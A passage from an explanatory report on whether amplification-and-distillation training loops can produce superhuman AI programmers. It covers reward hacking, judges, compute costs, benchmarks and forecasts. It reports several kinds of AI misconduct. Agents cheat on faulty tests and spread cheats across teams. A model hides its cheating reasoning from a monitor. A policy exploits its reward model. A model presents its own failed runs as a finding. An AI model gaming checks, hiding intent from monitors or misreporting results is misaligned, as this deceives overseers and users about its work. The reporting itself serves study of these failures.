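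This is a risk for any loop that uses teams of agents for amplification. One agent's cheat could turn up in many of the accepted attempts, and distillation would train the next model on all of them. Vaid didn't train any models, so these experiments didn't test that last step. The effect also faded quickly outside the shared conversation. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents with no exposure.

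Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents cut the share that cheated after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

### Better tests and formal proof

Engineers can prevent some cheating by limiting an agent's access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss, though agents could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

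Another measure was to let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A training loop could copy this by rewarding justified refusals, but it would need a verifier that could tell an impossible task from a difficult one.

None of this helps with honest mistakes or poor code. The agent in METR's first study couldn't see the tests, and none of the pull requests METR reviewed was ready to merge. More tests would catch more mistakes, but the SWE-bench Pro audit found that tests that specify too much reject valid solutions.

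Formal proof goes further than testing. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, which leaves no untested cases to exploit. But someone has to write the specification, and it can have gaps too. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

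A correct result has a complete definition for a sorting routine, but much of what users want has no equally complete definition. A training loop that rewarded programs for provably meeting an incomplete specification would also reward any that exploited what the specification left out. Formal proof therefore works best for parts of software with short, exact definitions, where the verifier is most like the rules of Go.

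### Human review

People can judge qualities that tests leave out, but they often disagree. The maintainers in METR's second study rejected about a third of the human solutions that their own projects had accepted. They rated those solutions 90% ready on average, so the disagreement was mostly over finishing touches. A reward based on a single yes-or-no review would still be very noisy.

Reviewers' consistent preferences are a bigger problem than random noise, which training can average out. If reviewers tend to approve code that looks tidy or comes with a confident explanation, the loop will produce more of both, whether or not the programs work better. Human review is also too slow to score every attempt in a large training run, so developers use it mainly to check samples or to train a model that scores the rest.

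### Models as judges

METR's 2025 study identified how well models can judge code as an important open question. If they can reliably reward good documentation and readable code, the gap between tests and human judgement may not be a lasting obstacle.

Models can already catch many cheats by reading records of the attempts. Zhong and colleagues found that models detected 86–89% of the cheats on short problems, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files.

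In the earlier example, a model solves a task 1% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong attempts, so 83% of accepted attempts are wrong. If a judge keeps all the correct attempts, removing 89% of the wrong ones lowers that share to 35%, while removing 42% lowers it only to 74%.

The detection rate may also fall once the judge becomes part of the reward, because the loop then favours cheats the judge misses. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. After heavy training, the model still cheated but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. DeepSeek had a related problem when its policy learned to exploit the model that scored its reasoning steps.

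It is safer to use a judge to guide the search and tests to make the final selection. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) did this in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, with a coding agent that rewrites its own supporting software. A judge compares two versions of the agent at a time by reading their code. The system then assigns each version a strength θ, so that version i beats version j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). Strong versions get priority for further changes and for testing, which costs much more than a comparison. With o3-mini as the coding model, the best version after 30 rounds of changes solved 35.1% of 225 tasks. An earlier system that relied on tests alone and tried 80 versions solved 30.7%.

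The project also shows how selection can inflate a score. In a run with a Qwen model, the best score was 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but the best version scored 31.1% on the full set. When many versions are scored on the same 50 tasks, the highest score tends to be partly due to luck.

Judges do worse when they have no result to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, and the others did about as well as chance. Other researchers agreed with those preferences 77% of the time.

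Some of the models' errors were crude. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

The human figure overstates how often experts agree. When Baig and colleagues first collected the researchers' opinions, agreement was 53%, close to chance. It reached 77% after pairs of researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores. For most pairs of proposals, then, there may be no consistent expert opinion for a judge to learn.

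Unlike a research proposal, code can at least be run, so the TASTE result is more relevant to early design decisions, such as how to divide a system into parts, which a programmer has to make before there is anything to run. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports more encouraging results for decisions of this kind. It takes points in long tasks where an agent had to choose a direction, and labels the better choice by what happened later. Models trained on these choices showed better judgement and completed more tasks. The method still needs a later result to learn from, and it may take months or years to find out how easy a program is to change.

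## How much does each round cost in software, compared with Go?

Each round of the loop has four costs: generating attempts, running the environment they take place in, evaluating the results and updating the model. In Go, almost the whole budget went to generating games. In software, all four costs can be large, but the biggest difference from Go is how much the model learns from each attempt.

### One round in numbers

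In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero's network had about 40 convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board. One pass through the network takes about 17 billion arithmetic operations. With 1,600 passes per move and 150 moves per game, a game takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and a batch of 25,000 games takes about 10²⁰. Testing new networks over 400 games each adds about 6%, and updating the weights adds less than 1%. The same method gives 2.4 × 10²³ operations for the 40-day run, which is close to Patel's figure of 3 × 10²³.

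A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, and six for each token it trains on. These estimates leave out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small training run in enough detail to apply the rule. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 coding problems. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

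Professional software work usually needs longer attempts and larger models. The last column of the table assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes a million tokens per attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord says it is reasonable to guess that OpenAI's o3 writes a million tokens on a task that takes people about an hour and a half.

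| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Cheng and colleagues | Long software tasks (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per round | 25,000 games | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Length of one attempt | 150 moves | up to 16,384 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Operations to generate one attempt | 4 × 10¹⁵ | up to 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations for the whole round | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | up to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| Training signal from one attempt | 150 sets of move probabilities and a winner | one score | one score |

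A round of the small run takes at most about a seventh as much computation as a round of AlphaGo Zero's. A round of long software tasks takes about 60 times as much as a round in Go, and 200 such rounds would take 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A big developer could run them, since that is about 1% of 10²⁶, a common regulatory threshold for the largest training runs, so the amount of computation alone doesn't explain why coding has been harder.

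The table leaves out the computation needed to run the environment. Updating a Go board takes almost none, but a coding model has to run programs. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, a benchmark of 50 short coding exercises took 2.6 CPU-hours, or about three CPU-minutes per exercise. At that rate, 8,192 attempts would take about 430 CPU-hours. Large projects can take much longer to build and test.

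A few long attempts can also hold up a whole round and leave expensive chips idle. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced the waiting by letting rounds overlap. Some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model, and the generating chips switch to the new weights even in the middle of an attempt. This reached about the same final performance as working in separate batches, but with less compute.

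Updating the model takes a much larger share of the computation in software than in Go. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes through its network to produce one training target, whereas a language model trains on every token it generates. By the rule of thumb, three quarters of the operations go into the update. Generation can still take longer than the update because the model produces tokens one after another, which uses the chips less efficiently.

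### What a model learns from each attempt

After hours of work on a program, a model may receive only a single pass or fail, so training reinforces or discourages every step equally. Training can identify useful habits only by averaging over many attempts.

For example, suppose that running the existing tests before editing raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, and that the model does this in half of its attempts. A difference of that size takes about 10,000 attempts to reach twice its standard error. Each attempt gives weak evidence about many habits at once, so training doesn't have to establish each habit separately. But AlphaGo Zero's search gets its evidence much more directly, by trying alternative moves from the same position. With the compute needed to generate one long coding attempt, it could produce training targets for over 7,000 moves.

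Ord measures the difference in bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token during pre-training, when it learns to predict human writing. Once the model can predict most of that information from context, about 3 bits per token remain. A pass or fail result gives at most 1 bit for the whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 if it takes a million.

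These are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord cautions that knowing a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Partial credit can also provide more information. A software grader could count the tests that pass, although a program that passes half of them may need a completely different design to pass the rest. Ord guesses that the shortage of information affects breadth more than depth, so a model may become very good at the tasks in its training while gaining less on others.

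Hard tasks take more compute because more attempts fail. A model that solves a task with probability 1/n needs n attempts on average for each success. When n is large, n attempts have only about a 63% chance of including at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 3n attempts. At a success rate of 1%, one success on the long tasks in the table would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations on average. With that much compute, AlphaGo Zero could play about 5,000 games and get over 700,000 move targets from them.

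The two problems multiply. If each attempt at a task takes ten times as many tokens and succeeds a tenth as often, each success takes 100 times as many tokens.

Many of the attempts also provide no training signal. With a success rate of 1% and groups of 16 attempts, about 85% of groups contain no success, so GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures. Khatri and colleagues got better results by leaving such groups out of the update, but only after spending the compute to generate them. They saved some generation by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

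### Ord's estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated that compute for reinforcement learning must increase about 10,000-fold to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in inference, the compute a model uses to answer.

The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Each shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, as compute rises 100-fold on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference, but from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, which is roughly half the slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute, so matching a k-fold increase in inference takes about a k²-fold increase in training.

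The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. If a 100-fold increase in training adds 33 points, adding 60 points takes about a 4,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, adding 60 points takes about a 7,000-fold increase.

Ord also compared how many tokens different models needed. OpenAI's o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its accuracy with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software issues. This fits the estimate if GPT-5 received another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which Ord had to assume.

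Developers could still scale up reinforcement learning cheaply at first because they had spent so little on it. If spending on it rises tenfold from 1% of the cost of pre-training, the total cost of training goes up by only about 9%. But once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The original post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, predicted in October 2025 that cheap scaling would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. The revision a month later allowed for a tenfold or 100-fold increase.

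### Training and search in board games

Training was a much better substitute for inference in the board game Hex than in language models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, where Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search. At that rate, replacing a 100-fold increase in search takes about 50 times as much training, compared with Ord's 10,000 times for language models.

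Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. This may be because knowledge of one Hex position carries over well to others. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found play in Connect Four and Pentago improved with compute in a similarly regular way, so at least the steady improvement isn't unique to Hex.

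The difference between 50 and 10,000 is too large to ignore, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Jones let the network grow with the training budget, while Ord considered further training of an existing language model. Jones also measured playing strength, which can keep rising after a percentage score has levelled off.

Studying board games also takes little compute. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), each position in Jones's 9 × 9 searches took about 4 million operations. Generating one token with a 14-billion-parameter language model takes roughly 7,000 times as many. Jones trained all 200 networks in about 500 GPU-hours, and a network could learn to play 9 × 9 Hex almost perfectly in under three hours on one graphics card.

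Ord also used Jones's work to estimate that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Each GPT model used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord took this to be worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference, citing Jones and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, and squared that to get the increase in reinforcement learning. But the exchange rate that Jones found in Hex implies a 225-fold (15²) increase in inference, which gives about 50,000 when squared, or a twentieth of Ord's figure.

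### Performance ceilings

The straight lines in Ord's charts must eventually flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Ord describes them as the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring such curves. They call their final training method ScaleRL, and describe the pass rate R_C after an amount of compute C as:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

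R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. More compute after that adds almost nothing unless something raises the ceiling.

Several changes raised the performance ceiling. With one training method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a better final result. A larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to surpass the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model.

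This makes it hard to defend any single ratio for trading training compute against inference compute. Near a ceiling, even a 10,000-fold increase in training compute might achieve less than a change of method that needs almost no extra compute. Ord's estimate describes how OpenAI's models improved over one period, and it may not hold for other methods.

The curves were predictable. In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first half closely matched the second. They report that DeepSeek used a similar number of hours, on a different type of GPU, to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. That was 3.75% of DeepSeek's pre-training compute.

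Most of this work was on mathematics. One run on both mathematics and code also followed smooth curves, but Khatri and colleagues left for future research the study of agents that work through many steps. Cheng and colleagues later found that the reliability of such forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and the kind of test. Forecasts based on contest problems may therefore not hold for work on large repositories.

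### Can training pay for inference once?

An important objection to Ord's argument is that developers can use the output of inference as training data, as in the loop. They then pay for the long reasoning once instead of every time someone uses the model.

Suppose an answer takes 100 units of compute with long reasoning and 1 unit without it. Answering a billion requests with long reasoning would take 100 billion units. Generating 10 million long answers as training data would take 1 billion, and a model that had learned to match them fully with short answers could handle the billion requests for another billion. Even if training took ten times as much compute as generating the data, the total would be 12 billion. The saving depends on how much of the improvement from long reasoning the model keeps after distillation, which Ord's charts don't measure.

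The estimate is also based on limited evidence. Ord had training curves from only one company, on versions of one mathematics competition. He acknowledges that the other large developers keep such data confidential, and infers from their similar results that none of them gets much better scaling. Comparisons between released models don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the underlying models and the way they were tested also changed.

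Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Ord's claim that such training is inefficient, because developers were also spending much more on it, but the training was evidently still useful.

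### Evidence that costs are falling

Better methods can get more capability from each operation. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to a proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points out that this loss doesn't capture what the model learns afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's example of three OpenAI models with almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, however, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149.

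Later training therefore made a large difference without better pre-training. Some of the gain probably came from longer reasoning during the test, which is Ord's point about inference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes that the tests behind these scores used different settings.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and credited rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post pointed out that the strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

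Ord had estimated that pre-training o3-era models took about 10²⁵ operations. On these figures, Anthropic kept advancing with total budgets less than ten times as large, so it didn't need anything like a million-fold increase. Ord's calculation counts operations, so it leaves out future improvements that make each one more effective. The budgets are still far beyond those of most researchers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller model from 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

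Evaluation is getting cheaper too. SIFT, the method in which Fu and colleagues had a judge compare versions of a coding agent before testing them, had these costs:

| Step | Cost | CPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new version | $0.12 | 11 minutes |
| Compare it with one other version | $0.044 | 15 seconds |
| Test it on 50 coding tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 hours |

Ten comparisons cost $0.44, less than a tenth of the price of a full test. A 30-step search with a Qwen model cost $34 and took 224 CPU-hours, about a tenth of the CPU time of an earlier method. Most of the speedup came from writing new versions while tests of older ones were still running, and the comparisons added to it.

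SIFT reduces the resources needed for only part of the loop. It changes the software around a model but not the model's weights, so it has no distillation step. It still requires real tests to confirm an improvement, and its best results relied on a judge stronger than the model doing the coding.

### Is compute or reliable evaluation the tighter limit?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, so faster researchers soon run short of it. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if AI quadruples research labour, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast with compute fixed, and four times as fast if compute also quadruples.

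But in this model, compute is valuable largely because developers can use it for evaluation. The two limits are hard to separate when a developer can get better evidence by running more tests. One of Fu and colleagues' searches, on a benchmark of terminal tasks, shows how much the quality of that evidence matters. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used to guide the search, and the highest-scoring new version solved 19. But it averaged 28.1% over three runs of the full 89-task benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge had preferred another version, which solved 18 of the 50 tasks but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark.

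The search had already found a much better agent, but choosing the agent with the highest test score would have missed it. This was only one search, and the developer could have corrected the mistake by paying for more extensive testing.

Compute is probably the tighter limit for tasks with short, reliable tests, such as contest problems or making a small routine faster. On these tasks, a developer with more compute can generate more successful attempts and train on them with some confidence.

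For most other software work, the lack of reliable evaluation seems to be the tighter limit, because a larger budget also produces more wrong programs that pass weak tests. To remove them, someone has to write better tests, review the code or wait to see how it works in use, which takes skilled labour or time as well as compute. Cheaper attempts make the shortage of evaluation worse because they produce more results to check.

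## Has the loop produced superhuman programmers?

A Go program is superhuman if it beats the best players. Programming has no single test like that, so the answer depends on the standard. One standard is winning programming contests, where each problem has a short, exact statement and a thorough set of hidden tests. Another is beating experts on bigger tasks that a computer can still score, such as speeding up a program or rebuilding one from its behaviour. A third is doing everything a top engineer does, including deciding what to build and judging whether the result is good enough.

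By late 2026, AI systems had outscored the best human team at a major contest and matched or beaten skilled people on many scored tasks. They still fell short on work whose quality people have to judge.

### Programming contests

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) performed at roughly the level of a typical contestant, with an average ranking in about the top 54% of entrants across ten contests on the website Codeforces. For each problem, it wrote up to a million programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. It amplified a model by sampling, but did not distil the results back into the model.

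OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two later models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. A version of o1 scored 213 points using a hand-designed procedure for choosing among its attempts. The newer o3, which had more reinforcement learning, scored 395.64 without that procedure, enough for a gold medal. In training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing that program's output with its faster solution's, a check that engineers would otherwise have had to build.

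At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best student team solved 11. OpenAI's entry, which competed outside the official ranking, solved all 12. GPT-5 produced 11 of the solutions, and an experimental model produced the last. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no student team solved. Neither company disclosed how much computation its system used.

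AI systems took slightly longer to win optimisation contests, which set problems with no known perfect solution and rank programs by score. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak won and OpenAI's entry came second. That December, an agent from Sakana AI won a shorter AtCoder contest against human entrants.

Programming contests have many of the features that helped the loop succeed in Go. The programs are short, the tests are thorough, and running them usually takes seconds. But the organisers have already done part of an engineer's job by deciding exactly what the program should do.

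### How long a task can a model complete?

METR tests models on longer tasks, mostly in software, and measures difficulty by how long the same task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which has the form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people 6.75 hours, so it still fails one in five tasks that take most of a workday. It succeeds on 21% of tasks that take 100 hours, and reaches 99% only on tasks that take about 16 minutes.

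In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

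The exact horizons are uncertain. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the time, METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and it had to guess how long people would take on many of those. The November update added longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also calculates human times from successful attempts only, and accounting for failed attempts raises the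 models' horizons by 28–47%.

The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty for models at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with length. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier than it looked, while the recent growth came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

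### Rebuilding whole programs

Some models have finished projects far longer than 27 hours when the specification was complete. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, a model must recreate an entire program without access to its source code. The model gets the documentation and some sample tests, and can run the original program on any input. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden from the model.

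One of the 25 programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the engineer would need 6 to 49 times as long. The model's version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a minor command, but the benchmark counts this as a failure because it requires every test to pass.

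A model that can run the original program has much of what AlphaGo Zero had in Go. If the documentation is vague about some unusual input, the model can run the program on that input and see what happens. It can't get stuck on an undecided question about what the program should do, because the original program's behavior already settles it.

The tests are also hard to cheat on. Epoch AI runs the finished program in a separate environment without the original, so the model can't pass by calling it. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

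These programs are open source, so models may have seen their source code during pre-training. However, the models succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results.

AI models still struggle with the largest programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the best score was 56%, by Claude Opus 4.7, and that every model failed on the most complex tasks. Newer models have come out since, but Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

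Hobbyists have used AI in a similar way to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes a three-month attempt to rebuild a first-person shooter. Three agents translated the game's machine code into C++, and a fourth reviewed their work. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and the rebuilt version started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps.

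The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out other parts that they treated as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory lookups with a method orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent missed many of these problems, partly because it relied on the explanations in the other agents' comments.

Heumann blames the lack of an objective definition of "correct". The team had asked for bug fixes and modern improvements as well as a faithful copy, so the reviewer couldn't tell a mistake from an intended change. The team temporarily dropped the improvements and set out to build an automatic check to show the agents whether each function behaved like the original. Without such a check, the agents could write most of a game in a month but could not reliably judge their own work.

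### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. People grade the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgement. For example, in one pilot experiment GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

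A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

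If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in a month, so models are also improving quickly at work that has no automatic check. Epoch AI has already dropped one such task, basic charting, from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Staff now partly automate that step.

These are a research organisation's tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about software engineering, but senior engineers also have to plan investigations, interpret confusing results and decide what matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from METR's November tests, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answers "no", based on early results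 from another Epoch AI benchmark.

### Does the pattern follow ease of checking?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found that progress had sped up on three. On those three, reasoning models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

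The fourth measure, WeirdML, doesn't fit so well. Models must write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and a computer scores the results, yet progress on the benchmark showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which models usually train. Epoch also notes that it had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

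Models also differ in ways that checking can't explain. Mathematics and software engineering both have plenty of checkable problems, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar imbalance on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank it first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

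MirrorCode is a different kind of exception, because models still fail on its biggest programs even though these are as easy to check as the small ones. A reliable check makes training possible, but the model also has to succeed often enough to learn, and developers have to choose to train on that kind of task. Ease of checking predicts which kinds of task models do well on better than it predicts which model is strongest or how large a project a model can finish.

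### The forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about the near future in which AI systems do more and more of the research at a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027, they find a more efficient way to learn from the results of high-effort work, a method identified in the scenario as iterated distillation and amplification. The loop becomes more useful because models can by then judge subjective qualities of their own work, as well as whether it passes a test.

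With this and another breakthrough, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a cheap superhuman coder. It runs 200,000 copies, which together do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. Even so, algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. The company keeps its human engineers because Agent-3 is weaker at "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and experiments. This skill is harder to train because results take longer and there are fewer examples to learn from.

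The scenario's date was always tentative. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. As of early December 2026, the scenario's date for a superhuman coder is still three months away.

Some of what it describes came early. In 2025, developers were already training models on the successful results of long attempts, so the loop didn't depend on a breakthrough in 2027. The part about subjective quality has less support. In Hong's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. If such a model judged outputs in a training loop, it would reward the next model for repeating its weaknesses.

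In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that early progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Their expectations then changed quickly. They use the term "Automated Coder" for an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the time horizon he thought it would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

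That requirement is little more than a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their most aggressive forecast less than three months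 earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance.

All of them now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

The figure of 1.7 is about 2^0.8, which attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives about 1.2 and 2.4. The low end would be a modest effect, and the forecast relies more on this report than on any other evidence.

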